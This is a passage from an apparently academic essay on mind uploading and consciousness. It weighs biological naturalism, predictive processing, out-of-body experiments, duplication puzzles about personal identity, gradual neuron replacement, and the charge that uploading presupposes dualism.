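Colombo and colleagues take this as evidence that the isolated cortex is probably not conscious, or at least is less likely to be. This large piece of cortex may appear to fall asleep because the operation separates it from structures deep in the brain that keep the cortex awake. The result is therefore not clear support for embodied views, even though the cortex has also lost access to the body. A whole brain in a vat would still have these deep structures. The isolated cortex also had a history of disease, and it was still receiving oxygen and hormones from a living body.

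The electrical measure also has limits, since researchers validated it mainly on whole people, whose consciousness they could judge in other ways. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have strong slow waves while awake and evidently aware, so slow waves do not always mean unconsciousness. A better test would be to stimulate isolated cortex artificially and see whether it returned to a wakeful pattern. If it did, that would suggest the missing connections had been keeping it awake, and a device might be able to do the same. For now, the study mostly counts against the idea that engineers could copy a piece of cortex, run it by itself and expect experience to continue.

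### Prediction and staying alive

Seth has a more detailed account of how experience might depend on life. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects these guesses when the signals don't match them. He thinks what people consciously perceive is the brain's best guess.

Suppose that a brain expects the body's temperature to be 37°C and a sensor reports 38°C. If the brain treats the expectation as three times as precise as the sensor, its best guess is a weighted average:

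(3 × 37 + 1 × 38) / 4 = 37.25°C

When a prediction doesn't match a sensory signal, the brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction. But an animal that merely came to expect overheating would soon be in danger. Its brain can instead keep predicting a temperature of 37°C and make the body sweat until the sensed temperature matches. The prediction then works as a target. Seth thinks the brain's predictions about the inside of the body mostly serve this purpose of control, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad while visual experiences present objects in space. He suggests that beneath all other experiences there may be a formless feeling of simply being alive.

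To connect this with metabolism, he uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The surprise of a sensory signal o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is how probable the signal is according to the organism's model of itself and its surroundings. An organism can't easily calculate this, but it may be able to reduce a related quantity called variational free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D

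D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of the signal is from the best guess that its model allows. Since D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprise. An organism can reduce F by improving its guess, which lowers D, or by acting to receive a less surprising signal. A fish out of water, for example, receives signals that are very surprising for a fish, and it soon dies if it can't get back.

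Living things have to keep themselves within a narrow range of states, and Seth suggests that the same underlying process produces conscious perception. He finds it hard to separate what a cell does from what it is made of, because its activity keeps regenerating its material. A robot might regulate its battery and temperature, but this would not be self-production. He doesn't think that all living things are conscious or that life must be based on carbon, and he admits he may be wrong.

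The weaker conclusion here is that we can't understand human experience without understanding how the brain regulates a living body. Someone who believes in uploading can accept this and include the regulation in the emulation. The stronger conclusion is that only living things could have experiences, which the theory of prediction doesn't establish. A thermostat also acts to bring a reading back to its target, so regulation alone is not enough for experience, and it isn't clear why regulation by a living thing should be. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* raises a similar doubt about embodied theories in general, arguing that careful attention to bodily processes doesn't help explain why there is experience at all. Seth hopes that this question will seem less mysterious as scientists explain particular features of experience, as happened with the question of what makes things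 alive.

### The dispute over Seth's article

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but disagrees with him about prediction. He doesn't think that animals act in order to make their sensations predictable. His example is the male funnel-web spider, who spends almost all his life ambushing prey from a den. To mate, he has to leave it and face many uncertainties. A spider who always chose the least surprising option would stay in his den and leave no offspring.

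Seth had earlier replied to cases like this that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction doesn't keep anything the same for the spider, who was well off in the den. He also describes corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. A coral can do this at a good or a bad time, but it never receives a signal indicating which it was. One could say that natural selection registers the result over generations, but then "prediction" is only a metaphor and implies nothing about how an individual coral should behave.

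This is a strong objection to using surprise to explain everything organisms do. It doesn't refute a more modest theory of perception, and consciousness could still depend on some other feature of life. But it weakens the link Seth draws between metabolism and experience, since that link relies on prediction error being central to both.

Kleiner raises a different worry in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, and they are developing chips with continuous dynamics and robots with bodies. If a biological naturalist says one of these properties is what matters, she may soon have to count some machines as conscious or alive. If she instead picks whichever properties machines still lack, her theory will have to change each time machines gain one of them.

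Kleiner tries to escape this dilemma by defining biological naturalism. He starts from Putnam's hypothesis about pain and replaces its table of states and rules with a mathematical description of any kind. Biological naturalism is then the view that no such description captures what all creatures capable of pain have in common. An emulation is built from a mathematical description, so if this view is true, that description can't be what makes the emulation feel pain.

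The definition avoids the word "life", so someone who thought that pain occurs in immaterial souls, and that no mathematics describes them, would count as a biological naturalist. A naturalist who accepts the definition therefore still has to explain what living things have to do with consciousness.

Research on diverse intelligence, which looks for problem-solving in cells, tissues and machines as well as in animals with brains, makes the boundary between living and nonliving systems harder to draw. Seth discusses work by the biologist Michael Levin's group, which has made small moving assemblies from frog cells and from human windpipe cells, which normally stay in one place. Seth takes these assemblies as a sign of how much living matter can do that computers can't. They could also support Kleiner's worry. If biologists can rearrange living cells into forms that evolution never produced,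 and engineers can join such cells to electronics, it may be unclear whether some future system is alive. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires life would then have to say whether a system can be partly conscious, or conscious to no definite degree.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into two groups. The first thinks ordinary computers will never have certain large-scale abilities that consciousness requires. The second thinks a computer could match all the large-scale abilities of a conscious animal, such as memory, learning and flexible behaviour, and still lack experience because of what it is made of.

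He asks the first group to name an ability that is necessary for consciousness and show that computers can't have it. If frogs are conscious, this means finding something a frog can do that no ordinary computer could. Computers are still not very good at acting in a complicated world in real time, but he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't improve. He answers the second group with his argument about aliens with different chemistries, and adds that their view gives consciousness no psychological role. Two systems could learn, cooperate and talk about themselves equally well even if only one of them felt anything. He doesn't rule this out, but thinks that those who believe it need to argue for it.

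Seth's view has elements of both. He thinks that some biological forms of intelligence may be beyond computers, but his main claim is that even a good simulation of a living brain would not necessarily be conscious. That puts him largely in the second group on uploads, because a successful emulation would by definition have the large-scale abilities of the original person. He can answer that biology does affect what humans do, since it keeps us thinking and acting. But he would still have to accept that an upload could do the same things by other means and feel nothing, which Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons was meant to show is implausible.

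### Thought without sensation

If someone could think consciously without sensing anything, an acting body might not be necessary for experience. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, develops this idea into an argument:

1. There is something it is like to think, and this neither reduces to sensory experience nor depends on it.
2. If so, consciousness does not require sensory processing.
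3. If consciousness does not require sensory processing, then a conscious AI, supposing that one is possible, does not require a body.

Many philosophers accept that there is something it is like to understand a sentence, beyond hearing it. But the first premise requires more, because such an experience might be impossible without some words or images. Turner suggests that deep meditation may provide examples of conscious thinking without them. Some meditators report a state of pure consciousness in which all objects and sensations disappear. If that state contains no thoughts either, it isn't such an example, so he also appeals to people who are aware only of their thoughts while meditating or floating in a sensory deprivation tank.

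Turner also argues from the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its subject has a suitable thought about being in that state. Rosenthal holds that such a thought is enough for there to be something it is like for the subject, even if the state it is about doesn't exist. A thought that one is seeing a red bus could therefore produce an experience of a red bus without any sensory state. Turner claims that the first premise would be supported if Rosenthal is right or if pure consciousness is possible, but he doesn't claim to have proved either.

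The second premise is the most doubtful. Turner argues that if one kind of experience can occur without another, it can also occur without the processes that underlie the other. But the same processes might support both. Someone in a deprivation tank may notice only her thoughts while her brainstem still receives signals from her heart and lungs, which may help keep her awake. Turner considers a similar objection, that people might need sensory processing to develop consciousness but could later think without sensory experience. He finds nothing incoherent in this, but asks his opponents to explain how consciousness could depend on sensory processing if conscious thought doesn't depend on sensory experience. The signals from the heart and lungs suggest one way, since a process can be necessary for an experience without appearing in it.

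The third premise is true if having a body means being able to sense and act. Enactivists who emphasise self-production mean something else by it. Turner rejects their objection, but a meditator who no longer notices her body is still breathing. Her reports may show that a point of view can continue for a while without sensations, but not that it could continue without a living body, since every meditator who has reported such an experience had one throughout.

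## What a transfer would move: felt location, copies and the same subject

Turner's meditators describe losing all sense of having a body. Other people describe leaving their bodies and looking down at them from near the ceiling. Where a point of view seems to be is different from what bears it, meaning the thing that has the experiences, so these out-of-body experiences don't show that a point of view can leave the body. Experimenters can now shift the apparent location of someone's point of view while that person stays in a chair.

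### Seeing oneself from outside

In 2002 the neurologist Olaf Blanke and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had produced an out-of-body experience with an electric current. They were stimulating the brain of a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy through implanted electrodes as part of her evaluation for treatment. A weak current in the right angular gyrus, an area that helps to combine signals from different senses, made her feel that she was sinking into the bed or falling. With a stronger current, she seemed to be floating about two metres up and saw herself lying in bed below, though only her legs and lower trunk. The experience came back when they repeated the stimulation.

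One patient's case can't show how healthy people come to feel located in their bodies. Five years later, two groups studied this in volunteers. In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) had people wear a headset that showed their own backs, as if they were standing two metres in front of themselves. An experimenter stroked their real backs, and when the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, they felt as if the virtual body was their own. The experimenters then moved the volunteers away and asked them to return to where they had been standing. Scientific American reports that the nine women and five men ended up, on average, 24 centimetres too close to the virtual body, only about an eighth of the distance to it. Other participants drifted towards a mannequin, and some drifted slightly towards a metal block, so part of the effect may not depend on seeing a body.

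In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, Ehrsson (2007) showed seated participants their own backs, filmed by cameras two metres behind them. The experimenter touched each participant's chest, out of view, with a plastic rod while moving another rod towards a point just below the cameras. After two minutes of this, 18 participants rated statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). In a follow-up test, the statement that they were some distance behind the image of themselves averaged +2.1 when the two rods moved together and +0.5 when they alternated. Participants mostly denied having felt themselves float from their bodies to the cameras, a statement that averaged −2.1 when the rods moved together.

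Ehrsson measured sweating rather than drift, using electrodes on the fingers of 12 new participants while he swung a hammer at the point below the cameras. They sweated more after the rods had moved together than after the rods had alternated, and rated their anxiety higher (4.3 out of 10, compared with 2.6). An experiment with 11 other people made it unlikely that participants had merely learned to expect a blow whenever sight and touch coincided.

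The two set-ups shift where people feel they are in opposite directions, towards the body they see or towards the place they see it from. *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness* (Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke, 2009) compared them in 21 men who lay face down and watched themselves from two metres above. The men imagined dropping a ball and pressed a button when they released it and again when it would hit the floor. A shorter fall suggests that they felt closer to the floor. When an experimenter stroked their backs, the imagined fall took 736 milliseconds if the stroking they saw matched what they felt and 833 if it didn't. When the experimenter stroked their chests, as in Ehrsson's set-up, the times were 792 and 820 milliseconds, which was not a significant difference. These results support the drift towards the seen body better than the shift towards the cameras.

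Later results are mixed. The first study in *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* (2013) found a drift of 11.7 centimetres with matching strokes and 1.3 centimetres with mismatched ones, but the second found no significant effect. *Sliding perspectives* (2014) describes the drift towards the seen body as consistent across several measures, and *Multisensory Origin of the Subjective First-Person Perspective* reports consistent changes in felt location across three experiments. Researchers also disagree about what the illusion is. In *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, Pomés and Slater (2013) mention the objection that participants may simply recognise themselves in the picture without feeling that the virtual body is theirs.

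Even a much stronger illusion would not show that anyone had left her body. If Ehrsson had unplugged the cameras, his participants would have lost their view of the room but remained conscious, whereas anaesthetising them would have ended all their experience, including that of being behind the chair. Their apparent location was part of what they experienced, much as the moon's apparent size is part of what we see. Illusions like these can still affect what people believe about themselves. *A Virtual Out-of-Body Experience Reduces Fear of Death* (2017) describes a virtual-reality procedure that lets people occupy a virtual body and then leave it. Such an experience may make someone less afraid of dying, but it gives her no evidence that she will survive death.

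### Dennett in Houston and Tulsa

Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978) separates a man's point of view from his brain by hundreds of miles. The government asks Dennett to recover a warhead buried deep under Tulsa. The warhead gives off radiation that harms only brains, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He walks up to the vat, looks at his brain and tries to think that he is in there, being stared at by his own eyes, but he can't make himself believe it and still seems to be standing outside.

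While Dennett is underground in Tulsa, the radio links fail. He can no longer see, hear or feel anything, and it suddenly seems to him that he is in Houston. He jokes that he has changed location at the speed of light and thereby proved that the soul is immaterial. His brain had been in Houston the whole time and had only stopped receiving signals, so nothing had to travel from Tulsa.

The story doesn't settle where Dennett is, though he considers several answers. But he loses his body in Tulsa and goes on thinking, whereas he would presumably have stopped if someone had smashed the vat. Cosmelli and Thompson might object that the vat must be a substitute body if it can keep his brain conscious. Even so, both the brain and the vat stayed where they were when his point of view seemed to move.

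Similarly, an upload whose computer was in Iceland and whose robot body was in Paris would probably seem to itself to be in Paris. Telepresence of this kind changes where a subject seems to be, but a transfer would require the same subject to continue in a new medium.

Dennett's story also includes a change that looks more like a transfer. Scientists build a computer duplicate of his brain that receives the same signals as the original. They also install a switch that determines which of the two controls his new body. Dennett flips it back and forth and notices nothing. By the end, though, the two have drifted out of step, and the one that has had no control of the body can finally speak and complains bitterly about its imprisonment. The switch had never moved Dennett between the brain and the computer. If the computer was conscious, there had been two subjects having the same thoughts.

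### Two uploads of one woman

Suppose that engineers scan a dying woman in a way that destroys her brain, and run the resulting model on two computers in separate rooms. We can grant that both uploads are conscious and that each remembers her life perfectly. Gasser (2022), in *Personale Identität, Verkörperung und Personentransfers*, discusses a similar case, based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's teletransporter, in which a faulty machine rebuilds one traveller twice. The argument against survival goes as follows:

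1. The same procedure produced both uploads, so each has an equally good claim to be the woman.
2. The uploads are two subjects. If one gets a simulated toothache, the other doesn't feel it.
3. If each were numerically identical to the woman, they would be identical to each other.
4. So they are not both the woman.
5. Nothing makes one of them the woman rather than the other.
6. So neither of them is the woman.
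7. Whether an upload is the woman can't depend on what happens in another room.
8. So an upload would not be the woman even if it were the only one.

The third premise is a matter of logic. If Mary Ann Evans is George Eliot and George Eliot is the author of *Middlemarch*, then Mary Ann Evans is the author of *Middlemarch*. Someone could reject the fifth premise by claiming that a further fact, perhaps about an immaterial soul, makes one of the uploads the woman. Gasser mentions that some philosophers think personal identity consists in a basic fact that doesn't depend on any physical or psychological relation. But neither upload could discover this fact by examining its memories or circuits, and engineers wouldn't know how to make sure it held.

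The most common replies reject the seventh premise. One is that an upload is the woman as long as there is no branching, meaning that nothing else has an equal claim to be her. This gives supporters of uploading the answer they want in the ordinary case, but it has odd consequences. If her only upload wakes up on Monday, she has apparently survived. If a technician runs a second copy of the file on Tuesday, either she stops existing because of an event that doesn't affect the first upload, or she was never there on Monday. The rule also gives a patient reason to welcome the theft of her backup, since the theft could prevent a second copy from being run.

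The philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory is more flexible. Under this theory, a later being is the woman if it continues her closely enough and more closely than anything else does. The theory allows that the man who goes home from his scan with a headache is the original and the upload isn't. If a machine makes one perfect copy and another that matches only 75 percent of her characteristics, as in a variation Gasser considers, the perfect copy is the woman. She has no survivor only if the copies tie. But Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, reports the objection that this still makes identity depend on facts that have nothing to do with the upload, such as whether someone destroyed the original.

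Some facts about people depend on others in this way. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if he is on another continent. Whether she will feel a particular toothache doesn't seem to depend on others that way, which is why these replies are hard to accept.

Another reply denies that there was only one woman to begin with. On David Lewis's view, a person is made up of stages spread out over time, so two people can share their early stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Each upload would then be part of a person who existed before the scan. But Goldwater (2021) points out in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that philosophers who think objects are made of stages usually allow almost any stages to make up an object. On their view, the early stages of a trout and the later stages of a turkey make up an object, yet no trout has turned into a turkey. Lewis's view therefore avoids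 the contradiction, but we still need a reason to think that the upload's stages and the woman's make up one person.

Parfit gave a more radical reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that a person who divides is not identical to either of the resulting people, but denied that this matters. He thought that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that normally connect us to our past and future selves. On this view, if one upload would give the woman everything that matters in survival, making a second can't take that away. Parfit called the question of whether he would be one of the two, the other or neither "an empty question".

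This is a good argument against treating division as death. But it assumes that the relation between the woman and a single upload contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, which opponents of uploading doubt. Parfit described a harder case, in which a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica continues his life on Mars. He argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, but most people in his position would probably still want treatment for their heart. Even if Parfit is right, he only gives us a reason to care less about whether the same subject continues. The transfer claim is about the same subject, so it is still false when there are two uploads.

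### Chalmers and the hundred months

Chalmers has defended both sides. Goldwater sets out Chalmers's arguments, which concern a man called Dave. The first starts from a harmless scan, as in the case of the man with the headache. It is natural to say that the biological Dave, BioDave, is still Dave and that his upload, DigiDave, isn't. If the engineers had destroyed BioDave immediately after the scan, DigiDave would have been exactly the same, so it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could have made DigiDave Dave.

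The second argument starts from gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months the system, called Dave100, is entirely artificial. Dave presumably survives the first month, and each later step is just as small. Chalmers then speeds up the process until it takes hours, then minutes, and finally no time at all:

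1. Dave survives as Dave100 in gradual uploading.
2. If he does, he also survives as DigiDave in instant destructive uploading.
3. So he survives as DigiDave in instant destructive uploading.

The two arguments can't both be sound, because they give opposite answers about instant destructive uploading. Chalmers regards gradual replacement as the best prospect for survival. It never creates a second complete system beside the first. Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that uploading must include a dramatic moment when a computer assembles the data and a new being begins. Chalmers answered that there would be no such moment, because neurons would be replaced one at a time.

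Gradual replacement also deals better with duplicates. Suppose the surgeons secretly kept all of Dave's old neurons alive and later put them back together. There would again be two candidates, but they would not have equal claims. Dave100 would have been awake and talking throughout, while the other spent years as separated neurons. Someone who thinks a subject must be made of the same tissue could still choose the reassembled brain, but the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

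### How much small steps can prove

Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument about a man called Jack, who gets cochlear implants, then artificial aids to vision and memory, and finally has his brain scanned and replaced with electronics. Jack is still Jack after each earlier operation, so Kurzweil sees no reason why the last one should change that. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks all such arguments are fallacious because they imply that change is not real, and compares them to the paradox of the heap.

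One could reply that heaps have no precise boundary, so in such cases we can decide what to say. Hauskeller takes the same view of the ship of Theseus, which has all its planks replaced over the years. Whether we call it the same ship or a different one makes no difference to the ship. But he thinks it matters to a person whether she is the same self, and that she either is or isn't, whatever anyone calls her.

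He therefore offers another comparison. Water at 20 degrees stays liquid if we cool it by one degree, and then by another, but eventually it freezes. That change doesn't come from the vagueness of the word "liquid". Similarly, a self might survive many replacements and then disappear at some critical point, perhaps giving way to a different self.

Hauskeller is right that a series of small steps doesn't prove survival. In Parfit's example, surgeons replace his cells a few at a time with copies of Greta Garbo's until the person on the table is just like her. No single step seems to end his life, but it is hard to believe that he has survived as Garbo. Dave's memories and character, however, stay the same throughout, so Parfit's example doesn't show that Dave dies.

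The comparison with freezing water is less convincing. When water freezes, it stops flowing, and physicists can explain why. If another self replaced Dave's in the fifty-third month, nothing he said or remembered would change, and his experience wouldn't fade, since we are assuming that the system stays conscious. The only change would be that the experiences belonged to someone else. That may be conceivable, but then a self might also be replaced when a few ordinary neurons die. Until somebody explains why adding chips would replace the self and losing neurons would not, gradual replacement seems a reasonable bet for someone who already accepts that the artificial system would be conscious.

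Hauskeller has a better objection to Kurzweil's version. The earlier operations preserved Jack through a series of changes, but the last one copies him, so it isn't just another small step.

### Faxing a person

Goldwater develops this objection into a reply to Chalmers. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line, and why the paper was still there afterwards. He eventually realised that the machine sends instructions to a printer somewhere else, so only the information on the paper is transmitted. Since uploading a file works in the same way, he concludes that engineers could upload a person only if she were a kind of information.

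This is plausible for some things and not for others. A novel survives if someone scans the manuscript and then burns it, but if someone does the same to a painting, only a picture of it remains. Goldwater explains the difference by saying that a novel is an abstract type that can have many tokens, as in the example of *Middlemarch*, whereas a painting is a particular object. The main theories of personal identity treat people more like paintings. Even Locke's followers, who think that a person goes where her memories go, usually have in mind a brain transplant or a soul that changes bodies. In both cases, the original brain or soul moves to a new body instead of being copied.

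He then argues that gradual uploading isn't uploading. If he slowly replaced every fibre in a sheet of paper, he might still have the same sheet, but nobody would have received a fax. Dave100 is likewise a man with a replaced brain, or a cyborg, and his survival gives no reason to think anyone could survive being scanned and sent to a computer. Goldwater therefore rejects the second premise of Chalmers's argument.

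This breaks the link between gradual replacement and instant scanning, and it leaves Chalmers's first argument, against survival as DigiDave, with no convincing answer. But it doesn't show that gradual replacement is useless to someone who wants to leave her body. In Moravec's version, the software that takes over from each layer of the brain runs on a computer outside the patient's head. If each new part stays connected to the remaining neurons by radio, as in Dennett's story, the whole system ends up running across the room without anyone having sent a finished copy there. Goldwater might say that the new parts are outside the original object, so this is only a slow way of sending a copy. However, each part worked with the rest of the patient's brain from the moment it was switched on, and it is unclear why being a few metres away should prevent it from being part of her brain.

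If the transfer claim is true of anything, it is probably true of a process like this one. The process would need to be slow enough for the new parts to join a working system, and an original and a copy should never exist at the same time. A file on a disk doesn't meet these conditions, and Dave100 could lose the advantage as soon as someone ran a backup of him.

### The reader and the owner

Some supporters of uploading would say that people are like novels. Hauskeller answers that this comparison leaves out the reader. The marks in a copy of *Ulysses* tell a story only when someone reads them. According to Hauskeller, a mind needs a self in the way that a book needs a reader, and two selves could have exactly similar minds. Suppose that you and I read the same page at the same speed, so absorbed that neither of us thinks about anything else. Our minds might have exactly the same contents,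 but we would still be two different selves.

He considers a reply by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who holds that there is only one self. On this view, an experience is mine because it has a quality of immediacy, which all experiences have, so every conscious being is me. An upload would be me too, but I would have no reason to pay for one, because I would already go on living in everybody else.

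Hauskeller's example shows that exactly similar experiences can belong to different subjects, but not that a self is anything more than an organised brain. The reader of a novel is separate from the paper, but a functionalist will say that copying a brain also copies whatever does the reading. There would still be two readers, so copying alone doesn't preserve the original one.

Wang's objection also concerns ownership. He argues that consciousness depends on mortal computation, which can't be separated from its hardware. Such a system constantly uses energy, wears out, and has adapted to its own materials over its history. He concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If an upload isn't conscious, there is no point in its continuing. If it is conscious, it must have its own body and history, so the experience belongs to "it" and not to "me".

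We have already assumed that the upload is conscious, so only the second half matters here. Wang is right that every experience belongs to a particular subject, but so will the experiences I have tomorrow, and they will still be mine. He therefore needs to show that a subject can't continue when its hardware changes. He answers that a living brain repairs itself and keeps its individual character as its molecules are replaced, whereas engineers who replace its neurons interrupt this process from outside.

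That is a real difference between gradual replacement and ordinary turnover, though it may not be the one that matters. Surgeons who repaired a patient's brain with living neurons grown in a laboratory would also be intervening from outside, but few people would say the patient had been replaced by someone else. Her survival seems to depend on whether her brain makes the new cells part of its own activity. If chips could be integrated in the same way, Wang's argument wouldn't rule out survival. If mortal computation means they can't be, the problem is with the medium claim.

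### Whether to accept the offer

More philosophers think uploading would be fatal than think the person would survive it. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked whether someone would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain. About 54 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards "death" and about 27 percent towards "survival". Responses were more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, with about 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival. Since the teletransporter also makes a copy, some respondents probably object to the digital medium in particular. Anyone who thinks that an emulation would have no experience would choose "death", so we can't infer from the 54 percent how many would still reject the transfer claim if they were sure that the upload was conscious.

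In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb imagines a dying man who is offered uploading on his last day. The man wants to know whether he will still be there afterwards. Gäb takes this to be a question about a minimal self, the first-person perspective that makes some experiences mine. He argues that it is a coincidence that his minimal self is attached to a man called Sebastian, since he can imagine having been a Polynesian fisherman in the eighteenth century. If two people linked their brains so that one had exactly the other's thoughts and sensations, there would still be two owners. We cannot identify the owner from a body or a pattern of information, and we have no theory that would let us do so. The man therefore cannot know whether he would still be there after uploading, but Gäb thinks he should probably accept, because he has nothing to lose.

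Gäb's ability to imagine life as a fisherman doesn't show that he could have been one. He also says he knows that his minimal self lasts from one day to the next because he keeps having experiences that are his, but an upload would say the same about the day before the scan. It is hard to see why this would be good evidence for Gäb but not for the upload. If it isn't good evidence for the upload, Gäb may know less about his own past than he thinks.

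His advice also applies to fewer people than it might seem to. A healthy woman of thirty who agreed to a destructive scan could lose fifty years of life. Even the dying man has something to lose if the upload would be him, because the company could run it for centuries in conditions that he would hate and couldn't escape. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, describe two attitudes to such decisions. A cautious person refuses any change that might end her consciousness or her identity, while a "metaphysically daring" one bets that she will survive. Mandik argues that daring beings who made many backups might spread more successfully than cautious ones, even if every daring being had lost the bet, since each new copy would remember making the bet and believe it had won.

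## Whether the transferable pattern is a disembodied substance

Mandik's daring beings rely on backups, and a backup lets a person survive only if she is something a file can store. Many critics think such a thing would be the immaterial soul under a new name. This accusation is awkward for supporters of uploading because most of them are materialists.

### The charge

John Searle made the accusation in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which introduced the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching one shape to another. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics suggested that the program should simulate the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that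 the man could run this program too, by turning taps in a system of water pipes with one connection for each synapse, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The pipes would have the formal structure of the brain's activity without its power to produce mental states.

He then considered why anyone had expected otherwise, when nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He argued that people make an exception for the mind because they are still dualists. He admitted that, unlike Descartes, they don't believe in two substances, but he said they share Descartes's idea that what is mental about the mind has "no intrinsic connection with the actual properties of the brain".

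In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes how information "lost its body". Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information without mentioning what carries it. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether it arrives by flag or by telegraph. Hayles thinks this made it easy to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow from a brain into a computer without loss. But the definition doesn't imply that information can exist without a carrier. A kilogram of flour and a kilogram of nails give the same reading on a scale, yet a kilogram can't sit on the scale by itself. In *The Condition of Virtuality*, Hayles separates two steps that are easy to confuse. Writers first distinguish pattern from matter, and then they rank pattern above matter.

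Hauskeller thinks that uploading presupposes "a particular kind of Cartesian substance dualism", in which the mind is a pattern and the brain is replaceable hardware. He says enthusiasts extend this idea to everything else, as when one describes living organisms as "no more than walking algorithms". He calls this view information idealism, which holds that information is what ultimately exists and matter is only the form in which it appears. Fuchs borrows the term and objects that the view turns the mind into "pure form without matter". He also calls the hope of uploading a new gnosticism, after the religious movements of the first centuries AD whose members wanted to free the spirit from the material world.

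In 2026 the biologist Johannes Jaeger repeated the charge in an essay published both as *The myth of mind uploading* and as *The Cyborg Myth*. He finds it ironic that computational functionalism starts from a mechanistic approach to the mind and ends up close to dualism. His interview with Matthew Sheffield has a chapter titled "The accidental dualism of mind-as-software". Jaeger blames what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, mistaking an abstraction for a concrete thing. He also calls this the abstraction fallacy, but he uses the term more broadly than Lerchner, whose *The Abstraction Fallacy* argues that symbols need a conscious mapmaker.

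Between them, these critics accuse supporters of uploading of at least three things:

- believing that a mind could exist without any body
- treating an abstract pattern as a thing that can travel
- thinking that the body is worthless

Someone could be guilty of any of these and innocent of the others.

### Existing without a body

For Descartes, a substance is a thing that can exist without depending on any other created thing. In the Sixth Meditation (1641) he argued, roughly as follows, that the mind does not depend on the body:

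1. God could create anything that Descartes clearly and distinctly understands, just as he understands it.
2. So if he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could make the one exist without the other.
3. He clearly and distinctly understands himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and his body as a thing that takes up space and doesn't think.
4. So he is distinct from his body and could exist without it.

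The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that someone could be certain that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, although the theorem is true of every such triangle. Descartes replied that he understood the mind as a complete thing, not by leaving something out of a fuller idea. A functionalist can't make this reply about an organisation, because she describes a network without mentioning its material, as one can describe the shape of a vase without mentioning clay. Leaving the material out of a description doesn't imply that the thing described has none, so she has no reason to accept Descartes's conclusion.

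The two positions sound alike because both separate the mind from its present body. The difference is clearer in symbols. Let E mean that a certain mind exists, let M(m) mean that it is running in medium m, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Someone who believes in substrate independence claims at most:

for every medium m, ◇(E and not M(m))

Descartes claims something much stronger:

◇(E and, for every medium m, not M(m))

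A mind that doesn't depend on any particular substrate may still need some substrate, just as a choir can sing without any given one of its singers but still needs singers. The philosopher Bojan Žalec (2025) draws the same distinction in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*. The mind that supporters of uploading believe in is independent of a particular type of substrate, but not of substrates in general. He notes that most of these supporters are materialists, so one would have to call them monistic "dualists". Although he thinks uploading is implausible, he suggests that "thesis of independence" might be a less misleading label for their view.

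The most direct reply to the charge is that every token of a mind needs something to realise it. In *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, a debate between Alex McKeown and David Lawrence, McKeown argues that everything that exists is physical, so every mental process must occur in something physical. He concludes that a mind needs a body, but admits that this last step can be challenged, because air is physical and it would be odd to call it a body. A supporter of uploading can accept everything before that step. An upload would depend on its computer as completely as a person depends on her brain, and would stop if the power failed.

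Functionalism alone doesn't guarantee this reply, however. Putnam remarked in 1967 that a system consisting of a body and a soul, if there are such things, could be one of his probabilistic automata, since a soul could presumably have states. Functionalism is therefore neutral about souls, and anyone who wants to rule them out also needs McKeown's premise that everything is physical. Searle treats this neutrality as a symptom of dualism, because the same program could run on an electronic machine or a Cartesian mental substance. But accepting that a soul could in principle run a program doesn't commit anyone to believing that souls exist.

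Someone who combines functionalism with Chalmers's account of implementation has a reason to think that a Cartesian soul could not implement a brain's organisation, and so could not run a mind like ours. On that account, each part of a complex automaton must correspond to a separate region of the system that implements it. Descartes argued in the Sixth Meditation that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts, and a thing with no parts and no location can't meet this condition.

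Believing in souls doesn't make uploading more plausible either, because a scan records the brain and nothing in the procedure would transfer a soul. Brown (2024) defends uploading in the master's thesis *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* but concedes that the idea seems dualistic. Brown nevertheless finds it incompatible with substance dualism, because a dualist would have to make implausible assumptions about how souls move from one object to another.

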